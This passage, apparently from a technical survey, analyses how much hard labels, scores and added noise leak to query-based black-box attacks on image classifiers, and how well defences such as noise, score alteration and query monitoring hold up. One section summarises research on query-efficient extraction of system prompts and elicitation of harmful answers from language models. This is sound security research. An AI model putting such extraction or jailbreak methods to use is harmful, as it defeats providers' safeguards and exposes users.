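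The comparison also gives a stricter limit on labels than counting bits does. On a flat boundary, a label is the sign of the margin, so no estimate from labels can be better than the best estimate from exact margins at the same probes. With 700 queries, this limits the similarity to 0.068, while counting bits gives a limit of 0.080. Averaging achieves 0.054.

The table leaves out one practical advantage of scores. An attacker with scores can measure the gradient at the original photograph, whereas an attacker with only labels has to find the boundary and then stay close to it.

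### SignHunter and its label-only relatives

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's SignHunter uses scores to search for the signs of the gradient entries. It starts with a list of signs, moves every input value by the full permitted amount in the direction of its sign, and queries the model. It then flips all the signs, then each half of the list, then each quarter, and so on down to single entries. It keeps a flip unless the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is, falls below the highest value so far. RayS later applied almost the same search to hard labels, using the distance to the boundary instead of the loss.

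For the four-value gradient above, SignHunter starting from all plus signs would reach the correct signs, (1, −1, −1, 1), after eight queries. Five exact scores would have given the whole gradient. SignHunter needs more queries because it uses only whether each loss is higher or lower than the best so far, not by how much. But it can often stop early, because it tests the largest blocks first and the image often fools the model long before the search reaches single entries. Against a standard handwritten-digit model, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value, SignHunter succeeded on every image with an average of 12 queries, although each image has 784 values.

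SignHunter's probes are as large as the permitted change, so rounding would interfere only with flips that change the score by less than the rounding step. Rounding to two decimals would therefore stop few of the early comparisons, unless the model is extremely confident.

A numerical answer could reveal more than a yes-or-no answer. If each query returned the exact number of wrong signs in the list, there would be d + 1 possible answers, so finding all d signs would take at least d/log₂(d + 1) queries. For an ImageNet photograph, that is about 8,750 queries, compared with a minimum of 150,528 with yes-or-no answers. The real loss doesn't provide this count because it gives more weight to large gradient entries than to small ones, and a complete SignHunter search takes at least 2d queries.

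We estimate that hiding the scores makes each comparison in this family of searches take nearly four times as many queries. SignHunter, which uses scores, needs one query per comparison, while ADBA, the label-only attack that compares two directions at the same distance, needs between 3.4 and 3.9. The original RayS, with its ten-query binary searches, needed even more.

Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, ran 29 query-based attacks on the same networks and images with a common code base. They ranked score attacks and label-only attacks separately, so the benchmark does not give a single ratio for comparing them. SignHunter was the best of the score attacks that estimate gradients, and RayS was the best label-only attack based on random search. The overall winner in each group took part of its direction from a substitute model. Output resolution matters less for such attacks,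 because the attacker gets some of the information without querying the target. Zheng and colleagues also found that both types of attack needed more queries for images far from the decision boundary.

Success rates on ResNet-50 allow a rough comparison between attacks that use scores and attacks that use only labels. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Square Attack, which uses scores to test random square patches and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error, succeeded on 99.5% of images within 1,000 queries. With the same number of queries and the same limit of 0.05 on the change to each pixel value, the label-only attacks ADBA and DPAttack had succeeded on 93.5% and 97.5%. The tests used different samples of images and possibly different network weights, so a gap of a few points means little,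 but the results give no sign that hiding the scores protects this network.

The theoretical factor of π/2 and the factor of about four for sign flipping are better guides to how much the scores themselves help than the gap of more than 200 times seen with an early algorithm in 2018.

### Leakage from a language model

*Bits Leaked per Query*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, measures how disclosure affects attacks against language models. These attacks target a hidden property of the model or its reply, not a gradient. For example, an attacker might try to learn the text of a secret system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, or whether a request will get past the model's safety training.

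Let Z be everything the attacker sees in one reply, and T the hidden property. The paper defines leakage as the mutual information I(Z;T), in bits per query. Its main theorem states that an attacker who accepts an error rate of ε needs at least

log₂(1/ε) / I_max queries,

where I_max is the highest leakage that any single query can achieve. The attacker may choose each query based on earlier replies.

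The experiments covered seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The attacks tried to extract system prompts, obtain harmful answers, or recover text that the researchers had made a model forget. In the paper's rounded figures, an attack took about 1,000 queries when the attacker saw only the answer text, about 100 when the attacker also saw the logits, and a few dozen when the attacker saw the model's written reasoning. The paper also reports that seeing logits and reasoning together cut the number of queries roughly tenfold, which is hard to reconcile with a larger saving from the reasoning alone.

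Attacks that adapted to earlier replies needed roughly half as many queries when the estimated leakage doubled. On a logarithmic plot of queries against leakage, the slopes for the seven models were between −0.97 and −1.03, where −1 means exact inverse proportion. For attacks that only paraphrased a fixed set of prompts, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, so these attacks made little use of the extra information.

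The theorem fails in a simple case. Suppose T is the result of a fair coin toss and the model's reply states it without error. One query settles the matter and leaks 1 bit, yet for an error rate of 0.1% the formula gives a minimum of ten queries. The proof relies on Fano's inequality, which for a fair binary property actually gives a minimum of (1 − H(ε))/I_max, where H(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. For a property with K equally likely values, such as one of many possible prompts, the paper also derives

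((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I.

This version holds as long as I is the highest leakage per query, so the inverse relation to leakage is better supported than the log₂(1/ε) factor. But we can't infer much about gradients from the tenfold saving with logits. For gradients, exact scores reduce the number of queries by a factor of only about 1.6 at low accuracy.

### What random flips cost the attacker

Suppose the model flips its yes-or-no answer with probability p, independently for each query. A flipped label adds the probe's direction to the average with the wrong sign, so the average's expected component along the gradient shrinks to 1 − 2p times its original size. The scatter perpendicular to the gradient stays the same. The attacker therefore needs 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many labels to reach the same cosine similarity with the gradient.

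| Flip probability | Signal that remains | Labels needed, relative to no noise | Most information per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1.23 | 0.71 bits |
| 10% | 80% | 1.56 | 0.53 bits |
| 25% | 50% | 4 | 0.19 bits |
| 40% | 20% | 25 | 0.03 bits |

Flipping answers gives the provider little protection for the harm it does to ordinary users. If 10% of answers are flipped, users get a wrong label about one time in ten, while the attacker needs only 56% more queries. Flipping 40% forces the attacker to make far more queries but makes the service useless. Averaging would still work if the provider fixed the flips in advance, so that a repeated question always got the same answer, because every probe is a new input.

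Binary search is much less robust to flipped answers. On an ImageNet photograph, HopSkipJumpAttack needs 26 answers to locate the boundary. If 5% of answers are flipped at random, the chance that all 26 are correct is about one in four. One early error can leave the attacker far from the boundary, where all the probes return the same label apart from random flips.

### When noise reveals the margin

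Noise has a different effect if it is added before the model chooses a label. A provider might add random values to the input or the scores, or switch off random parts of the network for each query. When the same input is queried repeatedly, the label then varies most near the boundary and hardly at all far from it. How often each label appears therefore depends on the size of the margin, which can't be read from a noise-free label.

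Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (*PopSkipJump*, 2021) point out that attackers can estimate the label probabilities at any input as precisely as they like by repeating the query. Suppose a two-class model accepts an input with probability 1/(1 + exp(−S)), where S is the margin. Measuring S to within about 0.1 takes 400 queries when S is near 0. It takes about 40,500 when S is 6, because the model then rejects the input only about once in 400 queries.

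With this kind of noise, the attacker can even distinguish the plain filter from its distorted copy by their labels. At (1, 2), the plain filter's margin is 6 and the copy's is 2.2. Without noise, both would accept this input every time. With noise, the plain filter would reject it an average of 0.1 times in 50 repeated queries, and the copy about five times. An attacker who knows how the noise is distributed can use it as a scale to measure the margin, and therefore also the gradient's length.

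But the same noise makes tiny probes almost useless. When label frequencies change gradually across the boundary, a probe one-tenth as long changes them one-tenth as much, so the attacker needs about 100 times as many labels to detect the change. HopSkipJumpAttack's probes are so short that even mild noise of this kind hides their effect on the labels.

### How PopSkipJump adapts to noise

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues designed PopSkipJump, a version of HopSkipJumpAttack, for models whose answers vary randomly. It replaces the binary search with one that tracks uncertainty. The method assumes that the probability of the correct class follows an S-shaped curve along the line between two images, defined by its centre, its steepness and a background rate of flipped answers.

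The attack starts with a broad range of possible values for these numbers. At each step, it queries the point on the line whose label would have the most mutual information with them, then updates its estimates. If the labels turn out to be noise-free, this reduces to ordinary binary search. The search ends when ten more queries would save no more than about ten queries in the next gradient estimate.

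PopSkipJump then calculates how many probes are needed to match the expected cosine similarity that HopSkipJumpAttack reaches without noise. It uses the flat-boundary formula from the second section, adjusted for noise. When the only noise is flips with probability p, the adjustment replaces n with n(1 − 2p)². Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared the formula with simulated labels over a wide range of dimensions and sample sizes.

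PopSkipJump also uses much longer probes. On a CIFAR-10 photograph, each is more than half as long as the current distance to the original, or about 1,700 times as long as a HopSkipJumpAttack probe. Chen and colleagues had measured lower cosine similarities with longer probes, but PopSkipJump's final results on noise-free models hardly changed. Longer probes also change pixel values enough for an ordinary image file to record the difference. At a distance of 1 from the original, a typical pixel value changes by 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255.

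The main test of random flips used 500 handwritten digits. The researchers replaced 5% or 10% of the labels with a different class chosen at random. The table shows how much farther from the original each attack ended than it did without noise.

| Attack | Distance with 5% of labels replaced | Distance with 10% replaced | Median queries at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopSkipJump | 1.05 times | 1.08 times | 17,931 |
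| HopSkipJumpAttack | 3.5 times | 6.0 times | 13,108 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, majority of three labels | 1.3 times | 2.2 times | 40,813 |
| Boundary Attack | 34 times | 34 times | 27,551 |

Asking every question three times is both expensive and insufficient, because it spends as many queries on easy points as on difficult ones.

Without noise, PopSkipJump needed a median of 14,270 queries, so replacing 10% of the labels increased the number by a factor of 1.26. The formula for yes-or-no flips predicts 1.56, but some replacements here don't change the yes-or-no answer, because a random replacement turns a wrong class into the correct one only one time in nine. Accounting for this lowers the prediction to 1.27. With 5% of the labels replaced, the prediction is 1.12, but the median had already risen to 17,856, a factor of 1.25, perhaps because the attack has to estimate the noise level from a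 limited number of labels.

One of the paper's own experiments suggests that choosing the sample size carefully is not essential. On noise-free models, multiplying HopSkipJumpAttack's gradient queries by up to five led to more progress in each round, but the result after a given total number of queries stayed about the same.

### Randomised defences

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested PopSkipJump on models protected by Gaussian noise on the input, random cropping and resizing, or dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. After 32 rounds, its adversarial examples were about as close to the original inputs as those HopSkipJumpAttack found on the unprotected models. They conclude that these defences add almost no robustness against label-only attacks.

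This is true only for an attacker who can make many queries. At high noise levels, the attack could need a million queries. The researchers also measured distances by using the model's hidden probabilities to move each final image onto the true boundary. A real attacker would need further queries to check which side of the boundary the image was on. Noise that raises the number of queries tenfold is valuable if the provider can also limit queries, because a limit of 1,000 then protects the model as well as a limit of 100 would without noise.

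Javeri and colleagues compared several defences against score attacks. The table gives SignHunter's success rate on CIFAR-10 when it can make up to 1,000 queries and change each pixel value by up to 0.05. The last column is deduced from how each defence treats the top label, not measured in an experiment.

| Defence | SignHunter's success | Accuracy lost | Effect on label-only attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
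| None | 99.0% | – | – |
| Gaussian noise on the input | 66.5% | 1 point | Labels near the boundary become random |
| Gaussian noise on the logits | 38.8% | 0.6 points | Labels near the boundary become random |
| Adjusting the logits to mislead attackers (AAA) | 32.1% | 0.1 points | Almost none |
| Random scaling of all logits | 21.1% | None | None |
| Gradient confusion | 14.5% | None | None |

The defences that best preserve accuracy do it by leaving the top label unchanged, so they do not reduce what that label reveals.

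### The gradient-confusion defence

For each query, the gradient-confusion defence designed by Javeri and colleagues computes how the model's logits respond to small changes in the input. It then alters the returned probabilities so that the gradient an attacker would infer from them points away from the true one. If this changes the top label, the defence restores it. The method uses no randomness, requires no retraining, and adds about 15% to the time each answer takes.

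The defence preserves accuracy but distorts the class probabilities, making them a poor measure of the model's confidence. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to these probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, equivalent to moving 29% of the total probability to other classes. This 0.58 total exceeds the intended limit of 0.5, probably because the defence rescales the probabilities after applying the limit.

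The attackers' estimates remained surprisingly accurate. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the exposed direction differed from the undefended one by an average of 25 to 28 degrees (a cosine similarity of about 0.9). Label-only attacks succeed with far worse estimates, so the sharp drop in success rates must have another cause. With the defence in place, SignHunter's successful attacks took an average of 72 queries, compared with 230 without it, and Square Attack's took 11 instead of 112. Attacks either succeeded early or not at all, which suggests that the altered scores trapped the failed ones at points where no single step looked like an improvement.

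One of the paper's two theorems supports the idea that the defence misleads attackers who keep or discard each step according to the score. It gives a lower limit on the share of wrong decisions. For very small steps, this limit is about θ/180, where θ is the angle in degrees between the true and exposed gradients. At 28 degrees, at least about 16% of decisions are wrong. The other theorem, about attacks that estimate the gradient, is less useful. It shows that the defence raises the upper limit on how far such an attack remains from its goal, but this does not prove that the attack gets slower.

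Javeri and colleagues also tested two attacks designed to overcome defences. One averages ten answers for each input, and the other reverses direction when progress stalls. On ViT-B/16, an image transformer, the first succeeded on 24.0% of images and the second on 30.1%, compared with 33.8% for the ordinary Square Attack. Neither was a demanding test, and averaging doesn't help against a defence that always returns the same answer for the same input.

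An attacker could do better by ignoring the scores. The defence leaves every top label unchanged, so RayS, ADBA and DPAttack, which use only labels, would receive the same answers as on an undefended model. SignHunter, which uses scores, succeeded on 20.2% of images within 1,000 queries on a ResNet-50 with gradient confusion, while ADBA reached 93.5% on an undefended ResNet-50 with the same limits. Any defence that alters scores but keeps the labels can at best reduce the leakage to that of a hard-label model, which a provider could achieve more simply by not returning scores.

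### Limiting and monitoring queries

Limiting the number of queries hinders every attack that relies on them, but the attacker's accuracy falls slowly. While a gradient estimate is still far from the true gradient, the similarity between them grows with the square root of the number of labels, so the provider has to cut the labels to a quarter to halve the similarity. Some attacks would fit within almost any practical limit. DPAttack, for example, needed a median of just over 20 queries on commercial services. A limit per account is also weaker than a limit on the attacker's total, because several accounts can share the queries and average the signed directions into the same estimate.

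A provider can also reduce leakage without changing its answers by monitoring queries and blocking accounts that send many similar ones, which Blacklight is built to detect. This harms legitimate users only when the provider blocks them by mistake. However, attackers have evaded this kind of monitoring, so a provider cannot rely on it to limit how many useful queries an attacker makes.

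## How do the boundary's shape and the search dimension change the leakage?

The formula for averaging labels assumes a flat boundary and an attacker who probes in every direction. Real boundaries curve, so the labels around one point reflect a mix of the normals at nearby points on the boundary. Real gradients also lie mostly in some directions, and an attacker who can guess them needs far fewer labels.

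### What a bend does to the average

By the divergence theorem, the signed average of unlimited probes of length δ points along the average normal of all the boundary within a distance δ of the starting point, with each piece weighted by its area. Short probes therefore give the normal at the starting point, while long probes mix in normals from farther away.

Suppose a boundary between two classes with two input features runs straight and then turns by 60 degrees at a corner, and the attacker starts 0.1 from the corner. Probes of length 0.05 don't reach the corner, so their average gives the exact direction. Probes of length 0.2 give a direction 17 degrees off. For very long probes the error approaches 30 degrees, which puts the estimated direction halfway between the two normals. The boundary of a ResNet consists of many flat pieces that meet at corners like this, although the turns may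 be much smaller.

In thousands of dimensions, constant curvature mainly makes one label more common than the other. Suppose the boundary is a sphere of radius R around the region that the model classifies correctly. A probe of length δ typically moves δ/√d towards or away from the boundary, while the sphere curves away by δ²/(2R). For an ImageNet photograph, these distances are equal when δ is R/194. At that length, about 84% of probes cross the boundary, and the attacker needs about 1.5 times as many labels as on a flat boundary. With probes three times as long, the attacker needs 44 times as many as on a flat boundary. The average still points along the normal, because the sphere curves equally on all sides.

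A random probe moves slightly in every direction at once, so if the boundary bends towards the attacker in some directions and away in others, the effects largely cancel. The balance of the labels therefore depends mainly on the boundary's mean curvature, which is its curvature averaged over all directions along the surface. A boundary that bends sharply in only a few directions can produce about the same balance of labels as a flat one.

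### Between curvature and pixel rounding

Chen and colleagues' proof guarantees a cosine similarity of 0.9 on an ImageNet photograph only for extremely short probes, but later proofs allow longer ones. *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) improves the constant, which allows probes 1.5 times as long. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proves a different bound for perpendicular probes. Under that bound, probes more than 800 times as long as Chen and colleagues' limit retain at least 90% of the similarity that a flat boundary would give. Curvature can reverse the labels only of probes almost parallel to the boundary, and those probes contribute little along the normal. This helps explain why PopSkipJump could use much longer probes than HopSkipJumpAttack with similar results.

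In *GeoDA*, Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) added Gaussian noise of different sizes to one boundary point of an image classifier. The model misclassified every probe when the noise was very small, because no probe reached back across the boundary, and again when the noise was large. If the boundary were flat, about half the probes would have landed on the correct side however large the noise was, so the boundary must bend at the scale of the large noise.

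Pixel rounding makes it harder to avoid this problem with short probes. Ordinary image files store values in steps of 1/255, and a probe has to be about 1.5 long to change a typical value of an ImageNet photograph by one step. If the boundary curved equally in every direction, its radius would have to be about 300 to keep the number of labels within 1.5 times the usual number at that probe length. The space of such images measures only 388 from corner to corner. An attack through ordinary image files therefore depends heavily on the mean curvature being low.

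Li and colleagues' QEBA attack rounds each probe before sending it, then averages the changes that remain after rounding instead of the original ones. This corrects the probe directions but cannot help when rounding removes a change entirely.

### Attacks that assume a flat boundary

*A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019) introduces qFool, an attack that relies on an earlier finding by Fawzi and colleagues that boundaries curve little near adversarial examples. The paper does not measure the curvature itself. qFool adds random noise to the original image until the label changes, uses binary search to find a boundary point, and estimates the normal there. If the boundary is flat, the nearest boundary point has the same normal, so the attacker can return to the original image and search straight along the estimated direction.

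qFool then repeats the process from the new boundary point. It adjusts the probe length to keep the two labels about equally common, and adds queries to a round until they stop reducing the distance by much. On 250 ImageNet photographs it never needed more than four rounds, and most of the queries went into the last one. After about 10,000 queries on ResNet-50, the median squared change per input value was 1.03 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 1.15 × 10⁻³ for the Boundary Attack.

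These results allow a rough test of whether the boundary is flat. If it is, a search along a direction with cosine similarity c to the normal travels 1/c times the shortest distance to the boundary. Averaging 10,000 labels gives a c of 0.20, so qFool's images should be about five times as far from the originals as the nearest boundary point. DeepFool, which uses exact gradients, approximates that shortest distance. On VGG-19, an older image network, qFool's distance was 6.5 times DeepFool's, which is close to the prediction. On ResNet-50 it was 24 times DeepFool's. The assumption of flatness therefore fits VGG-19 fairly well but fails on ResNet-50 at the distances where qFool was working.

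Liu and colleagues did not assume the boundary was flat in their targeted attack, where the attacker wants a particular wrong class. The attack has to start from an image of the target class, which may be far from the original, so it moves along the boundary in small steps and estimates a new normal at each one. It performed better than the Boundary Attack at first, but the two performed equally well after 100,000 queries.

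qFool also worked on two images in Google Cloud Vision, using only the top tag and ignoring the scores. It changed the top tag of a dog picture from "dog like mammal" to "hair" with 1,500 queries, and the top tag of a flag picture to "sky" with 500. A typical pixel value changed by about two brightness levels in the first image and less than half a level in the second. These two examples show that the attack can work on a commercial service, but they don't show how often it does.

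### How flat was the boundary that GeoDA found?

GeoDA, the attack by Rahmati and colleagues, also searches from the original image along an estimated normal, but over more rounds. They prove that the distance converges to the minimum if the attacker knows each normal exactly and the boundary's radius of curvature exceeds that minimum. When queries are limited, their analysis supports multiplying the number of queries by a constant factor each round, because an inaccurate normal does less harm early on. They used a factor of about 1.4 in their experiments, so nearly a third of the queries went into the final estimate.

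The table compares GeoDA's median distances on ResNet-50 with the distances predicted for a flat boundary. The predictions use the averaging formula and a shortest distance of 0.16, calculated from the DeepFool result that Liu and colleagues report for the same network. GeoDA's comparison lists DeepFool at 0.026, which appears to be the square of this distance.

| Total queries | Labels in the final estimate | Predicted distance, flat boundary | GeoDA's reported distance |
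|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 | 4.3 | 11.76 |
| 5,000 | 1,500 | 2.0 | 3.35 |
| 20,000 | 5,800 | 1.0 | 1.06 |

The prediction is almost exact at a distance of about 1. Farther out, GeoDA does worse than it would on a flat boundary, probably because the normals there differ from the normal at the nearest boundary point. The comparison is approximate because the two papers used different image samples, but it is stronger evidence than either paper offers alone that the boundary has low curvature close to the photograph.

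Like HopSkipJumpAttack, GeoDA averages probes from both sides of the boundary. On a flat boundary the two sides are equally informative, so discarding one would double the number of queries needed. In *GSBA^K* (2025), a related attack that weights each probe by its score also benefited from using both sides, producing smaller changes to the image.

GeoDA needed fewer queries than HopSkipJumpAttack, which reached median distances of 14.56, 4.01 and 1.85 in the same comparison. But qFool and GeoDA were tested on VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, all convolutional networks from the mid-2010s, so their results don't establish that image transformers have equally flat boundaries.

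### Searching in fewer directions

An attacker can restrict the probes to a subspace, a smaller set of directions and their combinations. Let the search dimension m be the number of independent directions in the subspace, and let α be the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in it.

On a flat boundary, a probe in the subspace responds only to the part of the gradient inside it. The averaging formula therefore applies to that part, with m in place of d. The cosine similarity between that part and the whole gradient is √α, and every estimate from such probes stays in the subspace, so the two similarities multiply:

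cosine similarity ≈ √α · [1 + π(m−1)/(2n)]^(−1/2).

Suppose the attacker draws random noise on a grid of 16 by 16 colour blocks and stretches it to the size of an ImageNet photograph. The attacker then searches 768 directions instead of 150,528. If those directions contain 5% of the gradient's squared length, 100 labels give an estimate with a similarity to the gradient of 0.06, compared with 0.02 in the full space. But the similarity in the smaller space can never exceed √0.05, or 0.22, and above about 11,200 labels the full space gives a better estimate.

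The next table adds a larger subspace with 9,408 directions and an α of 0.25. Li and colleagues report both values for QEBA. All the similarities come from the formula, not from experiments, and the 5% is an assumption.

| Labels averaged | 768 directions, α = 0.05 | 9,408 directions, α = 0.25 | All 150,528 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
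| 10,000 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

With few labels, searching in the subspace reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of αd/m, which is 9.8 for the smaller subspace and 4 for the larger one. A random subspace contains on average a share m/d of the gradient's squared length, so the factor is 1. The attacker therefore saves labels only by choosing directions in which the gradient is unusually strong.

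Restricting the search improves the attacker's estimate because the same bits describe fewer unknowns. Each binary label still reveals at most one bit. The probes also move farther towards the boundary, by a factor of √(αd/m), which is 3.1 for the smaller subspace, so the attack can work from a less exact starting point.

The best search dimension increases with the number of labels. In the table, the smaller subspace is better up to about 2,200 labels, the larger one from there to about 59,000, and the full space after that. If α grew in proportion to √m, the best search dimension would be about 0.64 times the number of labels. The best subspace for an attacker therefore depends on the model and the number of queries.

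### Where QEBA gets its directions

QEBA follows the same steps as HopSkipJumpAttack but draws its probes from a subspace, chosen in one of three ways. The first version draws noise on a coarse grid and enlarges it smoothly, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. The second combines low spatial frequencies. The third computes gradients on other networks, which the attacker can inspect, and extracts their most common patterns by principal component analysis. For ImageNet, Li and colleagues used 9,408 directions for each subspace and took the gradient patterns from five pretrained networks.

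Their theorem says that, for very short perpendicular probes, the expected similarity is a constant times √(αB/m), where B is the number of probes. The constant approaches √(2/π), or about 0.80, as the number of dimensions grows. This agrees with the subspace formula when B is small. In their example, B is 100, α is 0.25 and m is 9,408. They report a similarity of about 0.06, but the theorem limits it to 0.052, and the correct value is 0.041. The subspace therefore doubles the full-space similarity of 0.02, rather than tripling it as their figure implies.

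Doubling the similarity should cut the labels needed for each estimate to a quarter, but the saving for the complete attack was smaller. The table shows results for attacks aimed at a particular wrong class. It gives the share of 50 ImageNet image pairs for which each method reached a mean squared change of 0.001 per input value, or about eight brightness levels on a typical pixel value.

| Queries | HopSkipJumpAttack | QEBA, coarse grid | QEBA, low frequencies | QEBA, other networks' gradients |
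|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |

QEBA with 10,000 queries did nearly as well as HopSkipJumpAttack with 20,000, so searching in a subspace saved a little less than half the queries. The binary search in each round probably limits the saving, because a subspace does not shorten it. Restricting the search also prevents the attack from correcting any part of the image difference outside the subspace.

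GeoDA showed a similar pattern on ResNet-50. Restricting its search to low frequencies reduced the median distance from 11.76 to 8.16 with 1,000 queries, but only from 1.06 to 1.01 with 20,000. The formula predicts that this advantage shrinks as labels accumulate. Liu and colleagues also tested qFool with different numbers of frequencies and got the best results between 70 by 70 and 90 by 90.

### Letting a network generate the probes

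An attacker can also train a network to generate probes. *Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced NonLinear-BA, which does this with part of an autoencoder or another generative model. The generator turns a short list of random numbers into a full-size probe. Because it is nonlinear, it can produce patterns that a simple enlargement of random noise could not.

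The theory behind NonLinear-BA gives lower and upper limits on the expected similarity. All else being equal, a curved generator has a worse lower limit than a linear one, because its curvature adds to the boundary's. The paper also proves that some nonlinear generators have a better lower limit than a linear one. However, a better lower limit doesn't ensure a better estimate, because the actual similarity of either method could be well above its limit.

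Zhang and colleagues explain more clearly why a generator might help. QEBA's probes vary equally in every direction of the subspace, but a generator's probes can vary more along the true gradient than across it, which makes the labels more informative about the gradient. In their tests, a generator trained on other networks' gradients produced this extra variation along the true gradient on every dataset.

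Their attack, the Progressive-Scale Boundary Attack (PSBA), also searches for the best number of directions. It trains a generator at a low resolution and tests the attack on ten validation images with 1,000 queries each. It then increases the resolution until the average distance from the original image stops improving. Zhang and colleagues argue that the best number must lie between the extremes, because a small subspace misses too much of the gradient and a large one requires too many labels.

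Their theory doesn't predict where that optimum lies, which depends on how quickly α grows with m. Its guarantee for a finite number of labels is also too weak to guide the choice. The error term grows like m² ln(m) divided by the number of labels, so a useful guarantee for 28 by 28 colour values, or 2,352 directions, would require millions of labels. On a flat boundary, a number of labels proportional to m is enough.

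The best resolution found by the search was 28 by 28 on four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. On Face++, a commercial face-comparison service, it was 56 by 56. The agreement across the four datasets is less impressive because Zhang and colleagues had enlarged the MNIST images from 28 by 28, and the CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32, to 224 by 224 before classifying them. On these two datasets, the attack may simply have recovered the original resolution. Their direct evidence that gradients concentrate in low frequencies also comes from ten of the enlarged CIFAR-10 images.

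The table gives the success rates that Zhang and colleagues measured after 2,000 queries on ResNet-18 models, with 50 image pairs per dataset.

| Dataset | HopSkipJumpAttack | QEBA, coarse grid | QEBA, other networks' gradients | NonLinear-BA, autoencoder | NonLinear-BA, variational autoencoder | PSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2% | 60% | 4% | 46% | 58% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26% | 82% | 58% | 76% | 82% | 94% |
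| CelebA | 20% | 80% | 72% | 20% | 46% | 90% |
| ImageNet | 24% | 54% | 46% | 44% | 28% | 54% |

Restricting the search clearly helped on every dataset, but training a generator often added little. On ImageNet, PSBA only matched QEBA's coarse grid, which requires no training, and both versions of NonLinear-BA did worse. With 50 pairs, differences of less than about ten points could easily be due to chance. The ImageNet test also counted an attack as successful at a mean squared change of 0.01 per value. That is about 25 brightness levels on a typical pixel value, a change people would notice.

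### What a substitute model contributes

A subspace narrows the attacker's search but doesn't give the gradient's direction. The attacker can compute a substitute model's gradient exactly and use it as a first guess for the target's, since adversarial examples often work on more than one model.

Rahmati and colleagues added such a guess to GeoDA. They ran DeepFool on a ResNet-34 to get the direction, then drew probes that varied more along it than along any other. This reduced the size of the changes needed to fool ResNet-50. The two networks belong to the same family, so the test favoured the attacker. Zheng and colleagues' more recent Customized Iteration and Sampling Attack (CISA) also combines information from a substitute model with labels, and it adjusts its step size and sampling as the labels arrive.

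GeoDA controls the substitute's influence with a number β between 0 and 1. The probes have variance 1 along the substitute's gradient and variance β along every other direction. If the substitute's gradient has a similarity of 0.2 to the target's, using it with a β of one half reduces the number of labels needed for an ImageNet photograph by only about 4%, because the other 150,527 directions still produce almost all the noise. The attacker needs a much smaller β to reduce the number substantially. But then the estimate is biased towards the substitute's gradient even with unlimited labels, so errors in that gradient become harder to correct.

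An attacker can also estimate the gradient from labels and combine the estimate with the substitute's direction. If the substitute has similarity s, the label estimate has similarity c, and their errors are unrelated, the best combination has a similarity of about √(s² + c²) when s and c are small. For a substitute with a similarity of 0.2, adding 700 labels from the target raises it to only 0.207. Reaching 0.2 from labels alone would take about 9,900 labels on a flat boundary. Nearly all the accuracy in this example comes from the substitute, but a report of the attack would list only the 700 queries.

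Whether that accuracy counts as leakage depends on how the attacker obtained the substitute. If the substitute is a public network trained on public data, none of its information came from the target, and limiting queries would not remove that information. If the attacker trained the substitute on labels from the target, those labels leaked the information, and the training queries count toward the total.

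A defender can measure the two contributions by repeating the attack with the labels used to estimate the gradient replaced by coin flips and the binary searches left unchanged. QEBA's estimates would have an average similarity of zero to the gradient, because its probes are as likely to point away from the gradient as towards it. An attack that adds its estimate to a substitute's gradient would keep the accuracy that came from the substitute, and the difference between the two runs would be the accuracy that came from the target's labels.

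## Do labels reveal the structure of the data through the gradient?

The smooth patterns that let an attacker use fewer queries are also common in natural images, so the gradient might carry information about the data, and the labels might reveal some of it. Garcia, Chen and colleagues argue in *Less is More* (2023) that the labels do reveal such information, and that searching fewer directions can increase the amount.

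The argument concerns the data manifold, the lower-dimensional region of input space near which natural data are assumed to lie. Turning the object in a photograph gives another natural photograph, so it moves the image along the manifold, while random pixel noise moves the image off it. An adversarial example on the manifold could have occurred naturally, so it is an ordinary mistake of the model, which model designers would like to find.

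### From the data to the gradient estimate

Write M for the manifold as the model has learned it, G for the true gradients and G̃ for the attacker's gradient estimates. Garcia and colleagues assume that these form a Markov chain, M → G → G̃, which means that the manifold influences the estimates only through the true gradients. The data-processing inequality then gives

I(M; G̃) ≤ I(M; G),

where I is mutual information. The estimates cannot contain more information about the manifold than the true gradients do.

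Garcia and colleagues call the true gradients a "manifold distance oracle" because an attacker could use them to see which changes keep an image close to natural data. They call the estimated gradients a "noisy manifold distance oracle".

The inequality is a theorem, but it applies here only if the chain holds, which is an assumption. This assumption is nearly true for very short probes on a smooth boundary, where the labels depend only on the direction of the gradient. The labels of longer probes also depend on corners and bends farther along the boundary, which the gradient at the starting point does not describe. Letting G include the gradients at every boundary point would avoid this problem, but G would then describe almost the whole boundary, and the limit would exclude very little.

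A higher limit also does not mean that more information leaks. Garcia and colleagues claimed in their 2021 preprint that the estimate contains more information about the manifold when the gradient does. The 2023 paper corrects this, saying that the inequality gives only an upper bound, with no matching lower bound in general. The number of labels sets another limit. An attacker with 100 binary labels gets at most 100 bits from them, and so may gain nothing when the information in the gradient rises from 1,000 bits to 2,000.

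### A calculation with Gaussian data

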